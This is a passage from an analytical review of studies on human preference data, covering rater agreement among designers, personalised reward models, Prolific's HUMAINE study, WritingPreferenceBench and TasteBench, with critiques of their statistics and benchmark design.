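The published baseline of 0.625 is the share of 3–2 splits expected from random raters, which someone may have copied in place of the average majority. The designers' average majority was 0.741, which is about 5 points above the correct chance level but nearly 12 above the published baseline. The appendix gives the correct shares for random raters, so the significance tests should still hold if the researchers used those.

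### Sushi, films and photo-style images

The average tau over the nine design criteria is 0.152. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues took three larger datasets and repeatedly drew four items and five raters from each. The average tau was 0.144 for rankings of kinds of sushi, 0.216 for popular films and 0.302 for photo-style AI images.

The researchers conclude that designers agree about as much as film viewers do. Agreement about sushi seems a closer match, since only correct text scored higher than the films. The film figure is also less certain because viewers rated films from 1 to 5, which often produces ties, and the result depends on how the researchers broke them.

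These comparisons don't isolate taste either. Hönekopp's reanalysis showed that agreement depends strongly on how different the items are. If the four image models were closer in quality than the four models behind the photo-style images, designers would agree less even if their tastes were just as similar. The comparison still suggests that a reward model trained on photo-style preferences may do poorly with graphic design. All nine existing AI systems that Zhu and colleagues tested matched the designers' majority less than 55% of the time.

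### Why typography drew more agreement than colour harmony

Zhu and colleagues report that typography drew about twice as much agreement as colour harmony, and suggest that designers have clearer rules for type than for colour. But they had two typography criteria, and agreement was high (0.224) only on whether the requested text was present and correctly spelled. On typographic craft, where rules about spacing and fonts should matter most, agreement was 0.119, so close to colour harmony's 0.103 that the gap could easily be chance.

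A better explanation is that designers can check spelling against the prompt. The two colour criteria fit this explanation, with agreement of 0.144 on whether the colours matched the description and 0.103 on whether they went well together. Different panels judged the checkable and the stylistic criteria, so a difference between the panels could also have contributed. That difference was probably small, since the panels had almost the same level of agreement on overall preference.

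The criterion raters agreed on most was therefore largely about substance. A developer who kept only the criteria with the most agreement would get less noisy data, but the data would also reflect less of the raters' taste.

### Whether the designers formed camps

Raters can disagree because their ratings are a little noisy or because they belong to groups with different tastes. Training a single reward model on their ratings can average out the noise, but if half the designers prefer bold colours and half prefer muted ones, the model may learn a compromise that neither half wants.

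Zhu and colleagues argue that if designers were split into camps with different tastes, their votes would produce more cycles (majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A) than random rankings do. They found fewer cycles than in random rankings, and the difference was significant for four of the nine criteria. They concluded that designers share one weak ordering, with individual noise added to it.

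The argument fails in the simplest case, where designers split into a majority and a minority camp. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the three win every vote, so the majority preference matches their ranking and contains no cycles. This holds even if the two rankings are exact opposites. Producing more cycles than chance would take something like three balanced camps whose rankings rotate, as in the A, B, C example. The low count is evidence against that arrangement, but not against a split between majority and minority tastes.

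The average tau doesn't rule out two camps either. In a panel of five designers split three to two, four of the ten pairs are within a camp and six are between camps. If tau averaged 0.45 within camps and −0.05 between them, the overall average would be 0.15, about what the researchers found. A better test would check whether the same designers keep agreeing with each other from one prompt to the next.

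Zhu and colleagues compared individual designers and found one in each panel whose votes differed from the rest. In the style panel, the same designer was in the pair that agreed least on all five criteria. The researchers suggest giving such designers less weight in training or collecting a second round of votes. Collecting more votes is the better first step, because the existing ones don't show whether these designers are careless or have unusual taste. Careless votes deserve less weight, but giving less weight to unusual taste would remove part of what the dataset is meant to record.

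Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, asked 200 people to rate 88 everyday pictures and 88 everyday sounds. They repeated some items at the end, which let them distinguish unusual taste from inconsistent rating. They then correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and found that people with unusual taste in pictures tended to have unusual taste in sounds. The link remained after they allowed for how consistently each person rated the repeated items, so the unusual raters weren't all answering at random.

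Without repeated judgments from the same designer, the "noise" that Zhu and colleagues describe also includes personal taste, and the dataset can't show how much. Two designers agreed about 58% of the time on average. If each designer would also repeat only 58% of their own choices, nearly all the lasting preference in the votes is shared. If they would repeat 90%, most of the disagreement comes from personal taste.

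### How well one designer predicts the others

A developer who trains a model on these votes needs to know how accurate the model could be. Zhu and colleagues propose comparing it with a single designer who tries to match the majority of the other four, and they put that designer's accuracy at 0.741. But their formula divides the size of the majority by five, so it includes each designer's own vote in the majority they are supposed to predict.

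The correct figure can be calculated from how often the panel split each way. On a 5–0 pair, every designer matches the other four. On a 4–1 pair, four of the five designers match the majority of the others. On a 3–2 pair, the other four are tied 2–2 for each designer in the majority, which can count as half a match, and split 3–1 against each designer in the minority. The average match rate for a 3–2 pair is therefore (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5, or 0.3.

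| Split | Share of pairs | Counting the designer's own vote | Against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | | **0.74** | **0.60** |

Coin flips provide a simple check. A designer who votes by coin flip should match other coin-flippers half the time. The corrected method, which excludes the designer's own vote, gives exactly 0.5, while including that vote gives 0.6875.

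The researchers' second ceiling has the same problem. It is the score, 0.767, that a model would get if it were right on every 5–0 and 4–1 pair and guessed on the rest. But five raters flipping coins would also split 5–0 or 4–1 in 12 cases out of 32, and no model could predict which image wins those. For pure coin-flipping, this ceiling is again 0.6875.

The correction changes how good the researchers' own model looks. They trained a small model on the designers' votes, and it matched the majority on 61.1% of held-out pairs. That seems to leave 13 points to gain if the ceiling is 74.1%, but by the corrected figure of 60%, the model is already about as good as one designer. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers scored the model against all five votes.

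A model could score above 0.60, because one that learned the shared taste well could beat any single designer, whose vote also contains personal taste and noise. This model probably hasn't learned it that well, as it was right on only 65% of the pairs on which all five designers agreed.

### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of app screens

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, also found low agreement between professionals. Twenty designers each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, which corresponds to 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports the same figures to three decimal places, so it probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

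Agreement depended on the kind of screen. It was 72% for forms, whose purpose is obvious, and between 54% and 57% for login pages, media players, camera screens and pages of terms. Designers also differed in how readily they called one screen "much better", from 0.2% of pairs for one designer to 94% for another. A rater's severity cancels out in a plain choice between two outputs, but differences like this reappear when raters are asked how strong their preference is.

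To learn why designers disagreed, Peng and colleagues picked 106 pairs on which the designers had split almost evenly. Thirteen of the designers explained their earlier choices. Some wanted a few calm options, while others wanted everything in view. They also differed over light and dark colours, decorative pictures, and whether one button should dominate the screen.

These reasons suggest personal taste but don't prove it, because the designers could see their earlier choices while writing, and people in the experiment with secretly swapped chatbot replies readily justified choices they hadn't made. Peng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their models fitted to a single designer's votes predicted that designer's choices on new screens better than a model fitted to all twenty designers' votes, which couldn't have happened if the disagreements were only noise.

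## Finding one person's lasting taste in their past choices

Peng and colleagues modelled the choices of designers who had each judged 600 pairs of app screens. Few people would judge that many before using a chatbot, so researchers try to learn most of what they need from other people's choices and ask the new user for only a few.

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every reader, so it averages out opposing tastes (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that gives the majority's answer disappoints the same 49% of users every time.

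### A weight for each feature

A personal reward model scores every output on a set of features and gives each person a weight for each feature. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. With *J* features, person *i* gives response *y* to request *x* the reward

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

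Here φ_1 is the response's score on the first feature, which is the same for everyone, and λ_i1 is the weight that person *i* gives to it. The chance that person *i* picks A over B is σ(r_i(x, A) − r_i(x, B)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need estimating.

Suppose the features are warmth and detail, and a new user called Greta judges four pairs:

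| Pair | A's extra warmth | A's extra detail | Greta picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | A |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | B |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | B |

She seems to dislike warmth and to like detail. In pair 3 she gave up some detail to avoid warmth, so warmth probably matters more to her. Weights of −2 for warmth and +1 for detail would favour her choice in every pair. But −4 and +2 would make the same choices even more probable, and there is no point at which larger weights stop helping. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large weights. In this example, the best weights are the ones that minimise

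−log(probability of the four choices) + ½ (λ_warmth² + λ_detail²)

which gives −0.88 for warmth and +0.30 for detail. If A is now one unit warmer than B and two units more detailed, the difference in reward is −0.88 + 2 × 0.30 = −0.28, and Greta has a 43% chance of picking A.

But suppose Greta had been in the mood for some warmth when she judged pair 3, and had picked A. The best weights would then be −0.30 and +0.88, and her predicted chance of picking A in the new pair would be 81%. That one choice would make her look like someone who mainly wants detail and doesn't much mind warmth. With more choices, each one matters less, provided she doesn't make them all in the same mood.

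PReF also tries to choose informative questions. After each answer, it selects the pair of responses for which its prediction could be most wrong, given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

### Learning the features from other people

Developers don't have to name the features in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They look for a small number of patterns that can be mixed in different amounts to reproduce each person's choices. They had GPT-4 read the responses that scored highest and lowest on each learned feature, and it suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

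The weights are harder to interpret than such labels suggest. Doubling every response's score on a feature and halving everyone's weight for it leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so can blending the features into new ones. We can therefore draw definite conclusions about a person only from the predictions. A learned feature may also track correctness or flattery, and a large weight on a flattery feature could reflect a habit of rewarding compliments.

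In Barreto and colleagues' analysis, personal weights bring no benefit if everybody agrees, and the more flexible model may need more data to reach the same accuracy. If people disagree, the personal model can do better, but it needs choices from many people. The upper bound on its error doesn't fall to zero when a fixed group of raters makes more and more choices, because those raters may not represent everyone else. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a new rater. Collecting data this way is reasonable for learning features, but a dataset with one choice per person can't show whether anyone's taste lasts.

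### Tests on simulated raters

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated raters. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features of a response, including its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated rater either liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different raters. The reward model wasn't given the 13 features and had to learn its own. After ten choices from a new rater, it correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Thirty choices were enough for it to adapt well. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given ten of a rater's choices as examples, did no better than chance, though both models are now old.

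These simulated raters always picked the response that scored higher on their own likes and dislikes. Their repeat agreement would be 100%, so their taste was stable by design, and the experiment tests only whether a model can find it. In another experiment, the researchers used existing reward models as the raters. They suspect that personal weights would have a greater advantage with real people, because those reward models have partly averaged away people's differences. That may be right, but real people would also contradict themselves.

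Shenfeld and colleagues had an AI model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for long or for short responses. They also used PRISM, the collection of real people's conversations with AI described earlier. The method requires different people to judge the same responses, which PRISM's participants had not done, so an AI model supplied the judgments. Predictions were scored by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher than a single model used for everyone.

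Simulation remains common in newer work. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (October 2026) uses an AI judge's preferences to simulate users' clicks, and compares the judge's choices with those of human raters. This comparison can show that the judge's choices are believable, but not that any real person would keep making them.

### Tests on real people

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it tailored to those weights. Volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

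This shows that people liked the tailored responses, but not how much the tailoring to each individual mattered. If nearly all the volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, shorter answers for everyone would have won many of the same comparisons. Showing volunteers some responses tailored to somebody else would have separated shared preferences from individual ones. The researchers also don't mention any time gap between the two sets of 15 choices, so a volunteer's mood could have influenced both.

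In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on a larger number of real people. They learned the features from one group, learned each new person's weights from a few of that person's choices, and then predicted the person's remaining choices.

| Raters | New people | Choices from each | Accuracy with personal weights | Accuracy with one model for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
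| Simulated, with very different tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| Workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| PRISM participants | 643 | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |

The simulated raters were again perfectly consistent, and they compared the responses they liked best and least, so their choices were unusually easy to predict.

For the Reddit summaries, the personal model's gain over the shared model depends on how much data the shared model had. With 100 choices from each of 20 other workers, the shared model was right 60.0% of the time and the personal one 66.2%. With 150 choices each, as in the table, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.4, mostly because the shared model improved. Some of the larger gain was therefore probably due to better use of scarce data.

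The ten-point gain in PRISM is surprisingly large for about four choices per person. Two other personalisation methods did worse than the shared model on the new PRISM participants. The participants came from many countries and may differ more than workers summarising posts for pay, so personal weights could help them more. Giving each participant someone else's weights would be a good check here too. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would have little to do with individual taste.

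Bose and colleagues split each person's choices at random, so the test choices did not all come after the ones that set the weights. The results for the Reddit workers are still some evidence of stable taste. These workers labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, which would take 67 hours at a pair a minute, so a random sample of 50 choices must usually have covered many sittings. A mood that lasted one afternoon would have had little effect on the weights. But a random split also hides drift in taste, because the model learns from choices made both before and after the ones it predicts.

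A stricter test would fit the weights to choices made in January and use them to predict choices between new outputs in March. None of PReF, LoRe or the work of Barreto and colleagues includes such a test. The closest example so far is Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney patients, where models of the least stable participants tended to become less accurate in later sessions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before personalising a reward model, developers should ask whether the raters have stable preferences.

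### How HUMAINE works

Prolific's HUMAINE study (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) is far larger than any of these experiments, but most participants made few choices. Each participant picks a topic and writes messages, and each message goes to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, the participant compares the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety, and picks an overall winner. Participants can call a tie on any of these five questions. The task takes about 15 minutes.

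Petrova and colleagues recruited participants from the UK and the US by age, ethnicity and politics. An AI model checked for low effort, such as one-word messages, and participants who received three warnings had to leave. The ranking uses an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and has a term for each demographic group, but no terms for individual people.

By June 2026, Prolific had collected 50,769 votes on 51 models from 23,707 people, counting only votes with a clear overall winner. Prolific sells human ratings, including judgments of taste, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people's choices contain something AI can't predict.

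Returning participants in the study received new pairs of models, so nobody judged the same comparison twice. Each participant also had their own conversations, so no two people compared the same replies. The method in the previous section therefore can't divide the votes into shared taste, personal taste and noise. Prolific concludes that people mostly agree on which response is better when they pick a winner, but the study doesn't measure that agreement directly.

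### Why predictions stopped at 66%

Prolific tried to predict the overall winner from the conversation, using features such as length, hedging and flattery, along with an AI model's quality scores. Accuracy got no higher than about 66%. Close comparisons lowered the average, and accuracy was much higher when one reply was clearly better. Petrova and colleagues say that the system deliberately paired models when the winner was hard to predict, which probably made close comparisons more common. The same predictor might do better on randomly paired models.

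Information about the rater barely helped predict their choices. Prolific had an AI judge read both replies along with the rater's past reasoning, which changed accuracy by about a point. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences did not improve accuracy. Prolific also had an AI model explain some of the choices, turned the explanations into new features, and scored conversations on them without revealing the winner. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, even though the explanations had sounded convincing.

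This doesn't show that people lack personal taste, because most people in HUMAINE made too few choices for us to learn their taste. The dataset has only about two decisive votes per person. In Prolific's analysis of how people judge, 9,681 raters had made at least two comparisons and 2,386 had made at least five. By comparison, Barreto and colleagues used ten to thirty choices to adapt to a new person, even though their simulated raters were always consistent.

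The small number of votes can't be the whole explanation, though, because LoRe gained ten points in PRISM from about four choices. Its learned features may capture something that Prolific's features miss, or the PRISM gain may fail the check with swapped weights. Prolific could help settle this by trying LoRe on HUMAINE, but outsiders would struggle to do so because the company keeps the conversations private.

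### The 65% that seemed to explain the 66%

Prolific thinks a factor analysis independently supports the ceiling. This method looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for several related answers. One factor explained 65% of the variance in participants' answers to the five questions. Prolific takes this to mean that people mostly record a single overall judgment, and argues that that judgment's share of the variance is a natural ceiling on how well anyone can predict the winner. It says the match between 65% and 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

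The 65% describes how closely one person's five answers go together, while the 66% is how often a predictor correctly predicts the winner from the conversation. A high first figure doesn't guarantee accurate prediction, nor does a low one prevent it. If participants tossed a coin to choose a model and favored it in all five answers, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but no predictor could beat 50%. If they always chose the longer reply as overall winner and answered the other four questions at random, one factor would explain little of the variance, but a predictor that counted words would be right every time.

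The numbers also start from different baselines. Guessing gives 50% accuracy but explains none of the variance. If each side wins half the time and the predictor picks each side equally often, 66% accuracy means a correlation of 0.32 between predictions and choices (2 × 0.66 − 1). Squaring that gives about 10% of the variance. As shares of variance, the two figures are 65% and about 10%, so they don't match.

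The factor analysis does support the narrower conclusion that people who like one model overall tend to favour it on the separate questions too. A vote for a model's communication style may therefore partly reflect how well it did the task. Developers can't separate style from substance just by asking about each on the same form.

### What recurs in how people judge

Prolific found more consistency in how people's five answers fitted together than in which model they chose. About 42% of decisive votes were what it calls sweeps, where the four specific answers supported the overall winner, with at most one tie. Another 41% were focus votes, where only some of the specific answers favoured the winner and the rest were ties. The remaining 17% were flips, where at least one specific answer favoured the losing model, as when someone trusts one model more but prefers the other overall.

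Among people with at least two comparisons, the same pattern recurred 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even with different models and topics. That figure can't apply to sweeps as a whole, since 2.7 times 42% is more than 100%. It must be an average over narrower patterns, of which Prolific finds around 15. If all 15 were equally common, a person would repeat a given pattern 6.7% of the time by chance, and 2.7 times that is 18%. Most people would therefore still use a different pattern next time.

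Prolific regards this as a partly stable trait, though it may be a trait of how people fill in forms. Someone who rarely uses the tie button will produce many sweeps, and someone who uses it freely will produce many focus votes, whatever kind of writing they like. Using a rater's own history also raised the AUC for predicting ties from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Like severity, this habit shows up only because the form allows it, in this case by including a tie option.

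Some patterns come closer to taste, such as repeatedly choosing responses based on their communication style. This suggests that style matters a lot to the person, but not which style they like, and two people with this pattern could want opposite things. To learn which style each prefers, a researcher would still need data on features such as warmth and detail, and enough choices to estimate each person's weights for them.

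### The 1% that demographics explain

Demographics seem to reveal very little about how an individual judges. Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05 for patterns of judging, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Its headline says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge, but this is loosely worded. In the detailed results, the 1% refers to how much people write in optional comments.

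Petrova and colleagues found that rankings of an earlier set of 28 models varied with the raters' age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among people aged 18 to 34 in the UK but tenth among those aged 55 and over.

Both results can be true. Suppose 53% of younger people prefer model A to model B, but only 47% of older people do. The two age groups then rank the models in opposite orders, yet guessing a person's choice from their age would be right only 53% of the time. A developer can therefore use demographics to check whether a model suits a whole group, but not to work out one user's taste.

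### The repeat study

Prolific acknowledges that the choices it failed to predict could reflect either real preferences or people's inconsistency, and that only a repeat study can distinguish the two. It plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice. In its report on data up to June 2026, it said it had not run this study, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

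Under the formulas for repeat agreement, if people repeat between 55% and 66% of their choices, a perfect model of each person might be right only 66% of the time, and the present predictors could already be at that limit. If people repeat 85%, a perfect model could be right at least 85% of the time, which is at least 19 points better than the present predictors. Some of that gap might come from steady biases rather than taste. Prolific would also need to show people their saved conversations, because the models would write different replies in new ones.

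## Building pairs that differ only in style

If people in Prolific's repeat study make the same choices twice, they may be picking the more accurate reply both times. To stop accuracy from deciding the vote, researchers can build matched pairs, in which both outputs are equally accurate, grammatical and long. If they also randomize which side each output appears on, the remaining influences on the vote are mainly the rater's taste and passing state.

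### How WritingPreferenceBench matches its pairs

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, apply this idea to creative writing. Their benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing AI systems), WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts. They built it in five steps:

1. Two creative-writing instructors sketched tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. An AI model expanded each sketch into a full request, which the instructors revised until both approved it. One request asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard.
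2. Twenty AI models each wrote five responses to every request, making 100 per request.
3. Automatic screening removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.
4. Trained experts scored responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original and good enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 fundamentally flawed or off topic.
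5. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three experts preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and no obvious confound remained, such as a large difference in length.

The score gap rule accounts for most of the filtering in the last step. The agreement rule can only exclude pairs that at least one of the three experts scored equally, because if all three have a preference, at least two must prefer the same text. The gap rule makes the verdicts clearer but, like NVIDIA's filter, it discards pairs on which tastes differ, so the benchmark mainly reflects the taste its experts share.

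The pairs are also less closely matched than the design suggests. In English, winning texts averaged 1,450 words and losing texts 840. A few very long winners account for much of that gap, but the median winner was still 21% longer than the median loser. Always picking the longer text might therefore beat chance, and the score from doing so would be a useful baseline for the models.

Some differences in substance probably remained too. The experts' guidelines covered whether a text met every constraint in the request, had clear reasoning and, for non-fiction, was factually accurate. A text with a small factual error could pass the automatic screening and then lose because of that error.

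Finally, the researchers used the same scores to select the pairs and to decide the winners. Some of the large gaps must have come from an expert happening to score generously or harshly at that moment, so a fresh panel would probably disagree with some of the verdicts.

### How reward models and AI judges scored

Ying and colleagues tested 21 AI systems, all now more than a year old, on how often they picked the experts' winner. Sequence classifiers are ordinary reward models, while generative reward models write out their reasoning before they pick a winner. The other systems were general-purpose AI models, which saw both texts and had to choose on creativity, style and emotional effect. Averaging the published scores within each class gives:

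| Class | Systems | English average | Chinese average | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifiers | 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 67.0% | 62.1% | 81.8% |
| General models as judges | 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 68.7% |

Sequence classifiers average 52.7% over four models and two languages, and generative reward models average 64.6% over the same languages, a gap of 12 points. The researchers instead contrast 52.7% with 81.8%, the best generative model's score in English, which makes the gap 29 points, and suggest that judging style may require explicit reasoning.

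Reasoning can't fully explain even that gap. Another generative model the same size as the best one scored only 56.8% in English, below the best sequence classifier. Among the general models, those that reason at length did no better than the others. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also cites a 2025 study in which step-by-step reasoning could lower accuracy on creative writing.

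Ying and colleagues report that a sequence classifier with 27 billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones, but the evidence for this is weak. In English, the large classifier's scores are identical to those of AceMath, a small mathematics model, in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, probably because someone copied a row by mistake.

They also report that models' accuracy varies widely between genres, with AceMath scoring only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so 18.2% probably means 2 pairs out of 11. Someone flipping a coin would do that badly about 3% of the time. With 21 systems and 16 combinations of genre and language, we should expect some scores like this by chance.

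### What the drop from 95% shows

Reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude from the drop to 52.7% that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. The figures fit that explanation. If 90% of the pairs in a benchmark contained an error, a model that detected every error and chose at random on the other pairs would score 95% on that benchmark and 50% on perfectly matched pairs.

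A model with a definite taste of its own could show the same drop if its taste differed from the experts'. OpenAI's o3 picked the experts' winner in only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, while guessing on 600 pairs would usually give between 46% and 54%. Unless the order of the texts influenced its choices, o3 seems to have had a regular preference for texts that the experts rated lower. The question put to a model may also affect its choices. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked AI judges which of two stories was more creative, and every judge that had received further training failed a basic check that the base models passed.

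Showing each pair in both orders helps distinguish a judge with different taste from one with no consistent preference. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI judges 263 of the pairs in both orders. The judges were right 57.7% of the time on average, and 57.8% when given a written list of criteria. They gave inconsistent verdicts on between 10.6% and 78.7% of the pairs when the order was swapped.

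DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on 62% of the pairs when the order of the texts was reversed. Each of these pairs counts as half a point, since one of the two choices was right. Its overall accuracy was 58.4%, so it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text both times. Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on only 10.6% of the pairs but was right on just 57% of the rest. These calculations assume that both judges always named a winner. If so, the order of the texts accounts for much of DeepSeek's low score, whereas Kimi's choices were fairly consistent but often differed from the experts'.

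### Asking about accuracy and style separately

When researchers can't make the outputs equally correct, they can ask raters about correctness and style separately, as was done for spelling and typographic craft in the designer dataset. The main difficulty is the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking quality influences a rater's answers about everything else.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an early test of this with chatbot answers. They told AI models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority, and asked paid raters whether each answer contained a factual error. The instructions told raters to check facts online and to judge each kind of error separately where possible. The researchers then checked roughly 50 to 60 answers of each kind themselves. Leaving out answers in which the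 model refused the request, they found:

| Tone of the answer | Raters found an error in | The researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found more. With so few checked answers, the assertive ones may not really have contained more errors. But the raters clearly missed most of the errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident.

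Perhaps a confident tone discouraged people from looking things up. Another part of the experiment gives more direct evidence of a halo. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different request. Being off topic didn't make these answers' facts any less true, but raters still marked them as less factual and more likely to contradict themselves than on-topic answers.

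Asking separate questions can also change raters' overall judgment. Some raters in the study gave only an overall score, while others checked for errors first. The second group's overall scores followed the errors more closely. A researcher who wants people's usual overall choice should therefore ask for it before the detailed questions, or put the detailed questions to different people.

### Measuring the halo effect

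Raters may praise both an essay's style and its accuracy because some writers are good at both. Researchers therefore have to account for the essay's quality before concluding that there is a halo effect.

Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in twelve AI judges that each scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five criteria. A statistical model predicted every score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 out of 200 on every criterion, but the judge gives it 160 on all five. The extra 40 points on each criterion suggest that the judge had a good overall impression of the essay and let it raise every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* defines halo as the average correlation, across criteria, of the differences between actual and predicted scores.

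Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the AI judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. When the AI judges scored each criterion in a separate request, the effect fell by half. The equivalent with human raters would be to have a different person score each criterion.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an even simpler test, in which AI evaluators read the same text with different labels for who wrote it. They sometimes praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other. Since only the label changed, any consistent difference must have come from it.

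Asking raters about separate qualities is still useful, because their answers can contain more than an overall impression. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the PRISM conversations, in which people rated their preferred reply on seven qualities. Models that did well on one quality usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92 across 21 models. After the researchers removed what the seven ratings had in common, people who said a quality was important to them still gave relatively higher scores to models that other people had rated as strong on it. This link largely disappeared when the researchers paired people's priorities with the wrong qualities.

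Each question should also cover only one quality. PRISM asked whether a reply was "factual and informative", and longer replies scored higher. Because people gave one answer for both qualities, we can't tell whether they trusted the facts more in longer replies or just noticed that those replies contained more information.

### TasteBench and the first item

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Chance AI in which some of these controls failed. The paper uses "taste" to mean discernment, judged by a written standard. Three experts judged 250 pairs: 80 of visual works such as posters and photographs, 60 of book covers or passages, 60 of brand designs and 50 of technical items such as diagrams. All three agreed on 247.

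The researchers then tried rules that involve no judgment of quality. Always choosing the first item picked the better one in 95.6% of pairs, because whoever built the pairs had usually put the better item first. Choosing by a telltale word in the file name was right for 91.2%.

The researchers shuffled the order before testing five AI models, so always picking the first item would no longer work. All five models still scored 100% on books, brands and technical items. Their scores differed only on the visual pairs, where they ranged from 84% to 91%, or 67 to 73 pairs out of 80. The best and worst models therefore differ by six pairs, which is within the margin of error.

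Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the other pairs were too easy. But shuffling the pairs for the models doesn't correct the experts' votes. The experts' verdicts matched the intended winner in all 225 pairs the researchers checked. If the experts also saw the intended winner first, or could read the file names, those matches may partly reflect these clues.

For the next round, the researchers recommend these changes:

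- Randomise the sides when building the pairs. On a harder subset of 107 pairs, this cut the share with the better item first from 91.6% to 49.5%.
- Remove revealing words from file names, and check that a rule using only the names does no better than chance.
- Publish the scores of such simple rules next to the models' scores.
- Treat a category in which every model scores 100% as unmeasured, and find harder pairs for it.
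- Keep likes and clicks out of the correct answers, since popular work isn't necessarily well made.

Another of their safeguards, excluding any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree, has no effect with this panel. When three people choose between two items, at least two always agree. The rule could exclude pairs only if there were more experts or a "no preference" option.

### Close pairs and inconsistent votes

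Harder pairs bring a different problem, because people judge close pairs less consistently. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, measured this with summaries of news articles and conversations. For each original text, two AI models wrote several summaries, and software measured how similar the summaries were. The researchers then calculated

separability = (higher of the two within-model similarities) − (similarity between the models)

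Suppose model A's summaries have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, model B's have 0.6, and the average similarity between A's summaries and B's is 0.3. The separability is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If all the summaries are about equally similar, regardless of which model wrote them, the separability is close to 0.

For each text, raters compared five pairs of summaries, each with one summary from model A and one from model B. When separability was below 0.2, most raters preferred A's summary in some pairs and B's in others. When separability was about 0.4, fewer than half of the raters had mixed preferences.

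On 100 news articles, raters chose the same model in all five pairs 46% of the time. Even a rater with an 86% chance of choosing one particular model's summary in each pair would choose it in all five only 47% of the time, and a rater who flipped a coin would choose the same model in all five 6% of the time. Each pair also contained new summaries, so some reversals may have been sensible responses to different texts.

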